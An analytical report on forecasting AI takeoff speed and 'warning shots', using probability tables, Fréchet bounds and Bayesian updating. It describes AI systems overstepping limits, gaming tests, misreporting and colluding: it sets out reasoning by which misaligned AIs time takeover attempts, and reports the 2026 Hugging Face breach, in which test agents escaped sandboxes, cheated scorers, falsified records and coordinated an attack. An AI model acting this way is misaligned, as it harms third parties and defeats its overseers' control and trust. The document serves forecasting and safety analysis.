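The same argument applies to deployment. A million copies of an AI running for three years and 7.2 million copies running for five months both provide three million copy-years in which something could go wrong. If each copy-year carries the same risk, both takeoffs should produce the same number of incidents.

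Whether a fast takeoff would involve that much deployment depends on the kind of AI. Companies can give millions of people access to a new assistant almost immediately, and *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* describes a scenario in which they do so within months of an AI matching the smartest humans. Robots and automated factories would take longer to deploy because they have to be built first. A fast takeoff might therefore produce many failures involving software, fraud and hacking, but fewer involving physical machines.

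Even if every incident depends on capability, the length of takeoff still matters because people need time to recognise a failure. Suppose incidents are spread evenly over takeoff and it takes two months to establish what happened. In a five-month takeoff, only incidents in the first three months can serve as warnings, and the 80% falls to about 62%. In a three-year takeoff, it falls only to about 78%. If investigations take six months, the five-month takeoff will be over before anyone understands any of its incidents.

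### Uneven abilities and premature attempts

Kokotajlo's explanation for the absence of warning shots requires AIs to become good at judging their chances of winning before they are able to win. That might not happen if their abilities are uneven. For example, an AI that was excellent at breaking into computers but poor at predicting how governments respond to an attack could overestimate its chances and act too early. Such a mistake could also happen in a fast takeoff if some abilities improve faster than others.

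Competition between AIs could also lead to early attempts, because an AI that waits risks being overtaken by a rival with different goals. In the earlier example, an AI with a 5% chance of success today and a 95% chance in three months did better to wait unless its risk of replacement was above about 95%. The risk might be that high in a very fast takeoff. If companies replace their models every few weeks, an AI might have only a 3% chance of still being in use after three months. Waiting would then give it a 0.95 × 0.03 ≈ 2.9% chance of success, which is worse than the 5% chance from acting now. If the AI expected its replacement to share its goals, it would not have this reason to hurry.

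Having several rivals also makes a mistake more likely, because the first one to act is likely to be one that has underestimated how difficult a takeover is. Suppose AIs need a capability score of 100 to succeed. Each one makes its own estimate of the score it needs, and acts when it reaches that score. The estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20, and for simplicity they follow a normal distribution. If all the AIs improve at the same rate, the one with the lowest estimate goes first:

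| Number of AIs making independent estimates | Average score at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 83 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 35 |

With ten rivals, the first attempt typically comes well before any of them is ready. The calculation doesn't depend on how many months it takes to reach a score of 100, so it applies to both fast and gradual takeoffs.

Homogeneity matters here too, because a thousand copies of the same AI would probably make the same mistake. They should count as close to one estimate. If every copy of a company's model has the same values and similar beliefs, three to ten companies would give three to ten estimates. AIs could also correct for overconfidence by waiting until they were almost certain of success, although all the rivals would have to be that careful. In a fast takeoff, a failed attempt might come only days before a successful one.

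An AI that expects to lose could turn itself in instead of attacking. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* describes an amnesty that would give misaligned AIs some of what they want if they did this, such as a data centre with free electricity. Researchers could then interview the AI, recall other copies of the same model and use its confession to alert governments. An AI that could take over the world by itself would have no reason to accept. Kokotajlo's main worry was that people wouldn't keep their promises, and AIs that expected this might never come forward. A confession would fall below the severity scale, since the AI would not have harmed anyone.

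### When alignment is easy

Warning shots might also never come if developers find it easy to make AIs do what people want, because AIs would then have few serious alignment failures whether takeoff lasts five months or ten years. Criminals could still misuse AIs, so this argument works best if the forecasting question excludes misuse.

Harder alignment does not always lead to more warnings, however. If developers' fixes never worked, people would see repeated accidents and might stop using the AIs. If fixes worked only on weaker systems, takeoff could produce fewer warnings and be more dangerous. Developers would correct each small failure, companies would give AIs more responsibility, and the failures would seem to be under control until the AIs became too capable to correct. A gradual takeoff gives developers more time to make such fixes, so it could produce few warnings whether alignment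 stays easy or is only easy at first.

Forecasters run into a problem when they treat "slow takeoff" as a complete description of the future. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* criticises the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff partly because people can attach unstated assumptions to them, such as that a slow takeoff means people have recognised the danger, or that alignment is much easier. If alignment is easier in a gradual takeoff, that is a reason to expect fewer warning shots.

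### Which exceptions weaken the link, and which reverse it?

Patient, similar AIs would weaken the link between takeoff speed and warning shots by making warning shots less likely in a gradual takeoff. They wouldn't usually reverse it, because AIs could be just as patient in a fast takeoff, when they would have less time to make mistakes. Incidents that depend on capability or deployment rather than elapsed time would also weaken the link. If all incidents were of this kind, and people recognised them immediately, knowing the takeoff speed wouldn't help forecasters estimate the chance of a warning shot.

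To reverse the link, something has to make fast takeoffs more accident-prone or gradual ones safer. For example, developers in a fast takeoff might skip tests in their haste. If that raised the average from 0.2 to 0.3 incidents per doubling, the chance of an incident over eight doublings would rise from 80% to about 91%, while the chance in a gradual takeoff would stay at 80%. Rivalry could have a similar effect if fast takeoffs tended to involve many competing AIs and gradual ones tended to involve similar AIs that could wait without losing out.

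A connection between takeoff speed and alignment could reverse the link even if a longer takeoff always gives problems more time to appear. Consider a forecaster with these invented probabilities:

| | Gradual takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 60% | 20% |
| Warning shot, if alignment is easy | 10% | 5% |
| Warning shot, if alignment is hard | 80% | 50% |
| Warning shot overall | 38% | 41% |

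The overall probability of a warning shot is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.38 in a gradual takeoff and 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.41 in a fast one. This forecaster thinks a gradual takeoff makes a warning shot more likely whether alignment is easy or hard. They should still give a warning shot a slightly higher probability in a fast takeoff, because they think alignment is much more likely to be hard if takeoff is fast.

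## What is lost when the two questions are asked separately?

A survey that collects only the probability of a gradual takeoff and the probability of a warning shot would not reveal whether a forecaster believes in the usual link between the two, no link or a reversed one. The forecaster from the first illustrative table would answer 0.70 and 0.62. Readers might most want to know the probability of a fast takeoff without a warning shot, since that would leave people the least chance to prepare, but these answers are compatible with any value from 0 to 0.30.

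### How much the marginals leave open

Call the unknown probability of a fast takeoff without a warning shot x. The other three cells follow by subtraction from the totals:

- Fast with a warning shot: 0.30 − x
- Gradual without a warning shot: 0.38 − x
- Gradual with a warning shot: 0.62 − (0.30 − x) = 0.32 + x

No cell can be negative, so x has to lie between 0 and 0.30, and every value in that range gives a valid table. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For any two events A and B, they are

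max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper bound holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower bound holds because the probability that at least one of them happens, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), cannot exceed 1. P(A and B) must therefore be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a guide for risk analysts, traces the rule back to George Boole in 1854 and credits Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that nobody can tighten the bounds without information about how the events are related.

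All four of the tables below have the same marginals.

| | Gradual, warning | Gradual, no warning | Fast, warning | Fast, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible x | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Independence | 0.434 | 0.266 | 0.186 | 0.114 |
| Illustrative table | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Highest possible x | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.30 |

The first row describes someone who thinks a fast takeoff is certain to produce a warning shot and a gradual takeoff has a 46% chance of producing one. The last row describes someone who thinks a fast takeoff never produces a warning shot and a gradual takeoff has an 89% chance of producing one. These two people would give identical answers to the survey.

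Knowing only the direction of the link narrows the range for x. Ferson and colleagues show that if a fast takeoff makes the absence of warnings more likely, x must be at least as large as it would be under independence, which puts it between 0.114 and 0.30. For a forecaster who accepts the usual link, assuming independence therefore gives the lowest value their beliefs allow rather than a neutral middle value.

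One more number would complete the table, such as the correlation between two variables that each equal 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. In the illustrative table, the correlation between a fast takeoff and the absence of a warning shot is about 0.57. The marginals limit this correlation to between about −0.51 and 0.84. For example, a forecaster who answered −1 would be giving a fast takeoff without a warning shot a probability of about −0.11.

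### Why people fill the gap with independence

Anyone who puts the survey's answers into a larger risk calculation needs all four cells, and the easiest way to get them is to multiply the marginals, which assumes that takeoff speed and warning shots are independent. *Computing Probability Intervals Under Independency Constraints* (2013) reports the criticism that models requiring a complete joint distribution almost inevitably lead people to replace missing information with strong assumptions of independence. It instead calculates a range for each missing probability.

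*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) argues that independence is a substantive assumption that analysts should have to defend, and that they often make it because they asked experts about each quantity separately. Ferson and colleagues make the same complaint more bluntly, and point out that a lack of evidence for a link is not evidence that there is no link. The assumption is especially hard to defend for takeoff speed and warning shots, because many forecasters have explained at length why they think the two are connected.

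### The effect on an overall risk estimate

To see how much the assumption matters, suppose the forecaster also gives a probability of catastrophe for each combination. The probabilities in the second column are invented. The last two columns show how many percentage points each combination adds to the overall risk, calculated by multiplying its probability of catastrophe by its cell in each table.

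| | Probability of catastrophe | Points of risk, illustrative table | Points of risk, independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, warning | 5% | 2.80 | 2.17 |
| Gradual, no warning | 10% | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| Fast, warning | 20% | 1.20 | 3.72 |
| Fast, no warning | 40% | 9.60 | 4.56 |
| Total | | 15.00 | 13.11 |

Independence lowers the estimate from 15.0% to 13.1%. To find where the difference comes from, start with the independent table and turn it into the illustrative one. The probability of a fast takeoff without a warning shot has to rise by 0.24 − 0.114 = 0.126. The marginals must not change, so the two neighbouring cells (fast with a warning, gradual without one) each lose 0.126, and the remaining cell gains 0.126. The overall risk therefore changes by

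0.126 × (0.40 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.126 × 0.15 = 0.0189

or about 1.9 percentage points. The same steps work for any table with two rows and two columns:

Error from assuming independence = covariance × interaction

The covariance, 0.126, is the amount by which the probability of both events together exceeds the product of their separate probabilities. The interaction, 0.15, is how much more risk the lack of a warning adds in a fast takeoff (0.40 − 0.20) than in a gradual one (0.10 − 0.05).

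Medical researchers use the same quantity. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses it to determine whether two treatments given together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Epidemiologists also call it the interaction contrast, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* applies it to pairs of risk factors for a disease.

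In the forecast above, a warning shot halves the risk at either speed, which removes 20 points of risk in a fast takeoff but only 5 in a gradual one. This interaction is easy to overlook, because a forecaster who sees the risk halve in both cases might conclude that the effect of a warning shot does not depend on takeoff speed. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other when measured as a ratio, a difference or both. Only the difference matters here, since the overall risk is a sum.

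If a warning shot lowered the risk by the same number of percentage points at both speeds, assuming independence would not change the overall risk. For example, if the risk in a gradual takeoff stays at 5% with a warning and 10% without, and the risk in a fast takeoff is 30% with a warning and 35% without, the overall risk is 14.4% with either table.

Assuming independence can also make the risk estimate too high. The first set of figures assumes that a warning shot removes the most risk in a fast takeoff, but people in a fast takeoff might not have time to act on it. Suppose a warning reduces the risk only from 40% to 38% in a fast takeoff, and from 15% to 5% in a gradual one. The interaction is then −0.08, and the overall risk is 16.8% with the illustrative table and 17.8% under independence. A forecaster who does not know whether warnings reduce risk more in a fast takeoff or a gradual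 one cannot tell whether assuming independence makes the estimate too high or too low.

The four catastrophe probabilities also don't have to measure the effect of a warning shot. If warning shots are often absent from a gradual takeoff because alignment is easy, gradual takeoffs without them might be safer than those with them, even though a warning would always help people in danger. The rule still works in that case because it uses only the forecaster's probability of catastrophe in each cell.

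### Similar totals, different plans

The errors in single cells are much larger than the overall error of 1.9 points, which may seem tolerable when the inputs are so uncertain. In the illustrative table, a fast takeoff without a warning shot accounts for 9.6 of the 15.0 points of risk, or 64%, but assuming independence lowers that share to 35%.

This affects which precautions look worthwhile. A government might plan to wait for a warning shot and then impose strict controls on AI development. Even if the controls always worked, they could prevent only the catastrophes that follow a warning. Those account for 5.9 points of risk under independence, but only 4.0 in the illustrative table. By assuming independence, the government would overestimate the most its plan could achieve by nearly half and underestimate the value of precautions in place before any warning. The cells would be just as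 wrong even if the interaction were zero and the two totals agreed exactly.

Allowing for dependence between inputs typically changes the headline number moderately in some other risk models too. Iskandar tested this on a model for deciding how many imported animals to check for disease. One pair of uncertain inputs covers the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak, and another covers the accuracy of the diagnostic test. With no link between the pairs, the probability of losing more than 3 million could range from 0 to 47.5%. Allowing any link between them raised the upper limit to 52.5% and left the lower limit at zero. Iskandar built the example to demonstrate the method, so the size of the change does not carry over to AI, but here too, assuming no link mainly understated how likely bad outcomes could be.

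### Learning nothing from a warning shot

Two quantities are independent for a person if learning about one would not change that person's beliefs about the other, according to *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of ways to ask experts about related quantities. Someone who fills in the table by multiplication is therefore committed to keeping the same forecast of takeoff speed whether or not a warning shot occurs.

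If takeoff speed and warning shots are independent, the probability of a gradual takeoff after a warning shot is 0.434 / 0.62 = 0.70, the same as before it. In the illustrative table, the probability rises to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. If the whole period passes without a warning shot, the probability stays at 0.70 under independence but falls to 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37, in the illustrative table.

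Most forecasters would revise their view of takeoff after a major AI failure, using a link between the two that they had in mind but never wrote down. People relying on their published answers could not make that revision. They would have to rerun the survey after every serious incident, and they could not check whether the new answers were consistent with the forecasters' earlier beliefs. They also could not use somebody else's link instead, since Werner and colleagues treat dependence as part of one expert's beliefs, which an expert with different knowledge may not share.

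Separate answers can also misrepresent what forecasters disagree about. Two people might both give a warning shot an 80% chance in a gradual takeoff and a 20% chance in a fast one. If one thinks a gradual takeoff is 70% likely and the other thinks it is 30% likely, their overall probabilities of a warning shot are 62% and 38%. A survey that asked the questions separately would show them disagreeing about both, although they agree about how takeoff speed affects warning shots. Averaging their answers would not recover this agreement. In other cases, averaging two forecasters' joint probability tables can create a link between takeoff speed and warning shots that neither forecaster believes in.

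### When separate questions are good enough

Someone who cares about only one of the events needs only its marginal probability. For example, an insurer deciding how much money to hold against a major AI accident within five years needs the probability of that accident, whatever the takeoff speed. Separate questions also work for a forecaster who has considered whether the events are linked and concluded that they are independent, perhaps because they expect incidents to depend on how capable AI becomes and not on how long that takes. Multiplying the marginals then gives the correct joint probabilities, but the survey has to ask whether the forecaster considers the events independent.

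The gap between the Fréchet bounds is also narrow if either event is almost certain or almost impossible. Its width equals the smallest of the four marginals, which is 0.30 in the example. If the question were about minor damage, and the forecaster gave that a 98% chance, the probability of a fast takeoff without any minor damage would have to be between 0 and 0.02. With an interaction of 0.15, the choice of table could then change the overall risk by at most 0.3 percentage points.

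Very severe warning shots need more care. If a failed takeover attempt has a 2% chance, the probability of one during a fast takeoff is again between 0 and 0.02. This range hardly affects an average, but an agency preparing for that event would want to know whether its chance was zero or one in fifty. Ferson and colleagues raise a similar objection to the advice that analysts can safely ignore small correlations, because the advice came from work on averages of simple sums and products, while risk analysts usually care more about extreme outcomes.

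In other cases, the simplest test is to calculate the answer at both Fréchet bounds and see whether the decision changes. With the first set of catastrophe probabilities, the overall risk is 11.4% at the lower bound and 15.9% at the upper one. A government that would act on any risk above 10% needs no more information, because every possible table puts the risk above that threshold. If its threshold were 14%, it could not decide from the two marginals alone. Ferson and colleagues recommend starting with no assumption about dependence and then adding whatever assumptions the evidence supports, so that a range too wide for the decision gives people a reason to collect more information. Here the forecaster would need to answer only one more question, which is how likely a warning shot is in a fast takeoff. If the answer is 20%, the fast row must be 0.06 and 0.24, and the marginals determine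 the rest of the table.

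## How far should a warning shot change beliefs about takeoff speed?

Forecasters who fill in a joint table also commit themselves to a particular change of mind after a warning shot. Bayes' rule gives the size of that change from the starting odds and the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The forecaster in the illustrative table gives a warning shot an 80% chance in a gradual takeoff and a 20% chance in a fast one, so the ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The forecaster starts with a 70% probability of a gradual takeoff, or odds of 7 to 3. A warning shot multiplies those odds by 4, to 28 to 3, which raises the probability to 28/31, or 90%. If the whole takeoff passes without a warning shot, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.80 = 1/4, the odds become 7 to 12, and the probability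 falls to 7/19, or 37%.

People who agree on the ratio can still disagree after the event if they started with different probabilities. Someone who started at 30% would have odds of 12 to 7, or 63%, after the same warning shot.

The possible rise and fall also have to balance when weighted by their probabilities. The forecaster gives a warning shot a probability of 0.62, and 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 is about 0.70, the starting probability. Anyone who treats a warning shot as a sign of a gradual takeoff therefore has to treat its absence as a sign of a fast one.

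### Common incidents, rare incidents and silence

A ratio of 4 is right only for incidents of a certain rarity. The table below uses the constant-rate model to compare a gradual takeoff of three years with a fast one of five months. The forecaster starts at 70% in every row.

| Incidents per year | Likelihood ratio of at least one incident | Gradual takeoff, after an incident | Gradual takeoff, after none |
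|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 73% | Almost 0% |
| 0.54 | 4 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 94% | 67% |

When incidents happen five times a year, both views predict at least one, so seeing one barely changes the forecast, but seeing none in three years would be very surprising. When incidents are rare, seeing one is strong evidence and seeing none is weak evidence.

People can also be so confident an incident will happen that it doesn't change their beliefs when it does. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate published by Liron Shapira, Shapira asked the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan whether an incident far more shocking than the year's worst AI hack could make him take the danger seriously. Narayanan, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2050 at "literally zero", answered that he already expected "way, way crazier things". His estimate of zero also rules out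 any update, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

The ratios in the table apply to someone who learns only that an incident happened at some point during takeoff. Real observers also know when it happened, which can change how much they should update. In the constant-rate model, a gradual takeoff produces more incidents only because it lasts longer. An incident two months after the start is equally likely at either speed, so it should leave the forecaster at 70%. If takeoff is still going after five months, the forecaster can rule out a five-month takeoff whether or not there has been an incident. A forecaster can learn about speed from an incident as it happens only if there is some reason to expect a different rate of incidents in the two cases, such as wider deployment in a gradual takeoff.

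The same goes for the 37%, because by the time a whole takeoff has passed without a warning shot, people will know how long it lasted. Nobody is likely to need the figure as a forecast, but it is useful for checking whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent.

No warning shot has been observed so far, and this is weaker evidence about takeoff speed than a warning shot would be. Suppose a forecaster thinks a gradual takeoff is 70% likely, and gives a warning shot in the next three months a 10% chance if takeoff will be gradual and a 5% chance if it will be fast. A warning shot would raise the probability of a gradual takeoff to 82%. Three months without one would lower it only to 69%, because that was the likely outcome in both cases. Four such quarters in a row, with the same chances each time, would lower it to 65%.

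### What silence implies about alignment

The chance of a warning shot also depends on the difficulty of alignment, or making AIs do what people want. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that alignment is hard, whatever the speed of takeoff, and thinks warning shots are more likely if it is. The invented chances in the second column average out to the familiar 80% chance of a warning shot in a gradual takeoff and 20% in a fast one.

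| | Chance of a warning shot | Probability beforehand | After a warning shot | After none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, hard | 95% | 42% | 64% | 6% |
| Gradual, easy | 57.5% | 28% | 26% | 31% |
| Fast, hard | 25% | 18% | 7% | 36% |
| Fast, easy | 12.5% | 12% | 2% | 28% |

Each figure in the last column is the row's probability beforehand multiplied by its chance of no warning shot, then divided by 0.38, the overall chance of no warning shot. For the first row, that is 0.42 × 0.05 / 0.38, or about 6%. The last two columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

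If there is no warning shot, the probability that alignment is hard falls from 60% to 41%. That 41% averages over a probability of only 15% if takeoff is gradual and 56% if it is fast, so the absence of a warning shot is much less reassuring in the fast case. A gradual takeoff with hard alignment would almost certainly have produced a warning shot, while a fast one probably would not have.

Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty were independent before the forecaster knew whether there would be a warning shot, but the absence of one has made them correlated. A forecaster who missed this would multiply the 63% probability of a fast takeoff by the 41% probability of hard alignment and get a joint probability of 26%. The correct figure is 36%, twice its initial value. After a warning shot, the correlation is much weaker: the probability of hard alignment is 71% if takeoff is gradual and 75%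 if it is fast.

The reassurance also depends on the assumption that badly aligned AIs reveal their misalignment. Someone who takes the treacherous turn seriously might expect them to hide their aims, and expect AIs with good intentions to cause visible accidents more often. If the forecaster swapped the chances of a warning shot under hard and easy alignment at each speed, the absence of one would raise the probability of hard alignment from 60% to 76%.

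### Evidence and influence

A warning shot is evidence about how fast takeoff will be, but it could also change the speed, because a frightened government or company might slow AI development down. If a forecaster gives a 90% probability of gradual takeoff given a warning shot, that number could reflect both the evidence and the expected slowdown.

Two forecasters could give the illustrative table for different reasons. Anna thinks nobody will react to a warning shot, so for her the rise from 70% to 90% is entirely evidence. Ben thinks that without any reaction the chance of a gradual takeoff would be 56%. He gives a warning shot a 75% chance if the world is heading for a gradual takeoff and about 45% if it is heading for a fast one. After a warning shot, his calculation has two steps:

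- Evidence: the probability that the world was already heading for a gradual takeoff rises from 56% to 68%.
- Influence: he expects the reaction to slow 70% of the takeoffs that would otherwise have been fast, which raises the probability of a gradual takeoff from 68% to 90%.

Ben's joint probabilities are 0.56, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.24, the same as Anna's, so no question about the four combinations could tell them apart. But if a warning shot happens and everyone ignores it, Anna should stay at 90% and Ben should go down to 68%. They would also disagree about whether publicising an incident could provide more time.

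The effect of a pause on takeoff speed also depends on when it happens. A pause before takeoff delays the start but doesn't necessarily make takeoff last longer. A pause can turn a fast takeoff into a gradual one only if it happens during takeoff or leads to limits that are still in force then.

There are historical reasons to doubt that a warning shot would have a large influence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the example of Covid-19. Even the possibility that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic might have persuaded governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 that research was continuing with few restrictions. The book's website gives an example of a strong reaction, the American overthrow of Iraq's government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to remove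 its government. On this view, the size of the reaction to a warning shot depends heavily on whether people in power have a response ready.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

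METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had mostly received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI put more emphasis on their search for solutions. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of events and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, so the details are less certain than the overall account.

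The breach reaches the second level of the four-step severity scale, serious wrongdoing, because breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it. It falls short of major public harm because, although the agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, nobody died and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It was not a failed takeover attempt either, even though the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research computing clusters. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), which introduces a series of lectures by Christiano, the breach followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and differed mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

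A question about "serious wrongdoing or worse" would therefore resolve as yes, and one about "major public harm or worse" as no. It is less clear whether the incident meets the stricter standards in the 2020 debate. Hubinger required obvious harm from an AI already in use, but the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had not planned to release.

It is harder to say how probable the breach was under each view of takeoff. Gradualists expected flawed, beatable systems to do visible harm, and the breach is a good example. But people who expect a fast takeoff could also have expected it. Yudkowsky thought most intermediate systems would stay in laboratories, which is where the breach began. According to the website for his book, any warning would come from an AI far weaker than superintelligence. The agents were fallible. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but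 carried on because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found it.

Suppose the chance of an incident like this by mid-2026 was 90% on the gradual view and 60% on the fast view. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the forecaster should raise the probability of the gradual view from 70% to 78%. If the chance on the fast view was 80%, the probability should rise only to 72%. These guesses were made after the event, when people on both sides can easily believe they had expected it. A ratio of 4 would be hard to defend, partly because the breach happened before the arrival of the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as the start of takeoff.

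It would also be a mistake to count the breach several times. The agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's own infrastructure, and an application on another company's cloud platform. These break-ins came from the same models and the same set of tests, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. Treating them as three independent incidents with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 3.4 and wrongly raise the forecaster's probability to 89%.

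Forecasters may learn more from the breach about how likely warning shots are at each takeoff speed. Kokotajlo's argument that a gradual takeoff could pass without warnings depends on AIs judging their chances well and waiting. These agents took large risks for no benefit, which is a reason to expect more premature attempts in either kind of takeoff. However, they also tried to conceal what they were doing, and METR found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the agent records it evaluated. The evidence for Hubinger's point about similar AIs is mixed. Hundreds of agents cooperated readily without anyone arranging it, but others read the same messages and refused to take part.

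The breach also suggests how long people take to understand an incident. An agent left the first unauthorised message on May 12, and an internal team noticed some of the activity in late May. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, ten weeks after that first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. In the earlier example of a five-month takeoff where incidents depend only on capability, a ten-week delay would reduce the chance of a usable warning from 80% to about 58%. OpenAI now expects to do better, reporting that the monitoring system it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

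### The training pauses

OpenAI did slow down afterwards. It paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) on the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security and alignment work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI said the work had caused "delays to frontier research".

Earlier laboratory findings drew little response, so this larger reaction is direct evidence that a warning shot can influence the pace of AI development. The size of the effect is hard to estimate. OpenAI tightened its safeguards partly because of the breach and partly because of the expected abilities of Astra, its next model, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. One company's pause also does not stop its competitors. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical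 rate.

A forecaster like Ben, whose rise from 68% to 90% relied on influence, should therefore not assume that the reaction he was counting on has happened. The pauses came before takeoff on the AI Futures Project's definition, and they would lengthen takeoff only if they led to lasting limits. There were calls for such limits by November. thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wanted companies to pause progress on AI algorithms until their security and alignment work was ready.

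### Did forecasters change their minds?

The AI Futures Project published forecasts before and after the breach, so readers can check what moved them. In a discussion of its April update, the project said that evidence about the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue would help it predict the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August after the breach, added the speed-up and revenue figures to the model. Its timelines became slightly shorter.

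A much larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group said the biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo, who had the group's most aggressive forecast, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

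One of the group's methods applies Bayes' rule directly. The group discarded the simulated futures in its model that did not match the 1.7 figure and looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived in the rest. The median arrival date was February 2027. Adding a second condition, that the speed-up had been only 1.2 in May, gave a later date because it implied slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations.

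None of the six methods in the November update uses incidents as an input. To filter the simulations by the breach, the group would need a model that also predicted how often AIs cause harm. Lifland and colleagues say many factors influenced them, so the breach may have affected their judgement informally. Leaving the breach out of the calculations is reasonable if its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Omitting it also avoids some double counting, since the hacking skill it revealed should already appear in measures of AI capability.

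The forecasts also assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. This separates the evidence a warning shot provides about takeoff speed from its influence on takeoff speed, but it means the published dates would not change even if the group thought a warning shot had made a long pause much more likely.

Some people thought the November change was too large. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured only how far AI has sped up AI research. People who expect a long takeoff usually think the delay will come later, when a superhuman AI researcher has to become superhuman at everything else and runs short of data from other fields. They would have predicted the same findings, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for that part of takeoff. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds opposing evidence from data inside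 OpenAI, which suggest that the length of real research tasks AI can complete grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected.

In late November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, still disagreed about how likely it was that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AIs better than any human expert, although both had known about the breach for months. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports probabilities of over 50% for Kokotajlo and around 20% for Erdil. Their other major disagreement was about how AIs would treat people, and whether the fairly good behaviour of present systems is a guide to that.

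Christiano's case is the most interesting because he was the leading gradualist. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He once gave a fast takeoff the same chance, but the new forecast concerns a date rather than a speed, so it does not show how far his view of takeoff has moved. He does now expect much faster progress within a year or two, mainly because AI has begun to automate research, and he uses the breach to explain how a takeover might happen. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him describing a burst of AI discoveries in mathematics that October as a "warning shot" for many people, because machine learning might speed up in the same way. Those discoveries harmed nobody and were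 not a failure, so they do not meet this report's definition of a warning shot, but they are evidence for a faster takeoff.

A forecaster can therefore see a warning shot and still expect a faster takeoff than before. A forecaster who starts at 70% for a gradual takeoff has odds of 7 to 3. If the breach were 1.5 times as likely on the way to a gradual takeoff as on the way to a fast one, it would raise those odds to 10.5 to 3. If the measured acceleration in AI research were four times as likely on the way to a fast takeoff, the odds would then fall to 10.5 to 12, or a 47% chance of a gradual takeoff.

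## How do conditional tables and scenario questions keep the link?

After the Hugging Face breach, forecasters who wanted to update their takeoff forecasts had to guess how likely the breach had been before each kind of takeoff. A conditional table collects such probabilities in advance, and a spreadsheet can combine them with the probability of each kind of takeoff to give a joint distribution. The organiser may have to build that spreadsheet, since some methods for turning an expert's knowledge into probabilities handle only one quantity at a time, as Mikkola, Martin and colleagues complain in *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021).

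### Filling in a conditional table

The organiser starts by sorting every possible future into classes. Three are enough for a first survey, and the automated coder and superintelligence can mark the start and end of takeoff:

- **Gradual takeoff:** the automated coder arrives before 2046, and superintelligence does not follow within 12 months.
- **Fast takeoff:** the automated coder arrives before 2046, and superintelligence follows within 12 months.
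- **No takeoff:** the automated coder does not arrive before 2046.

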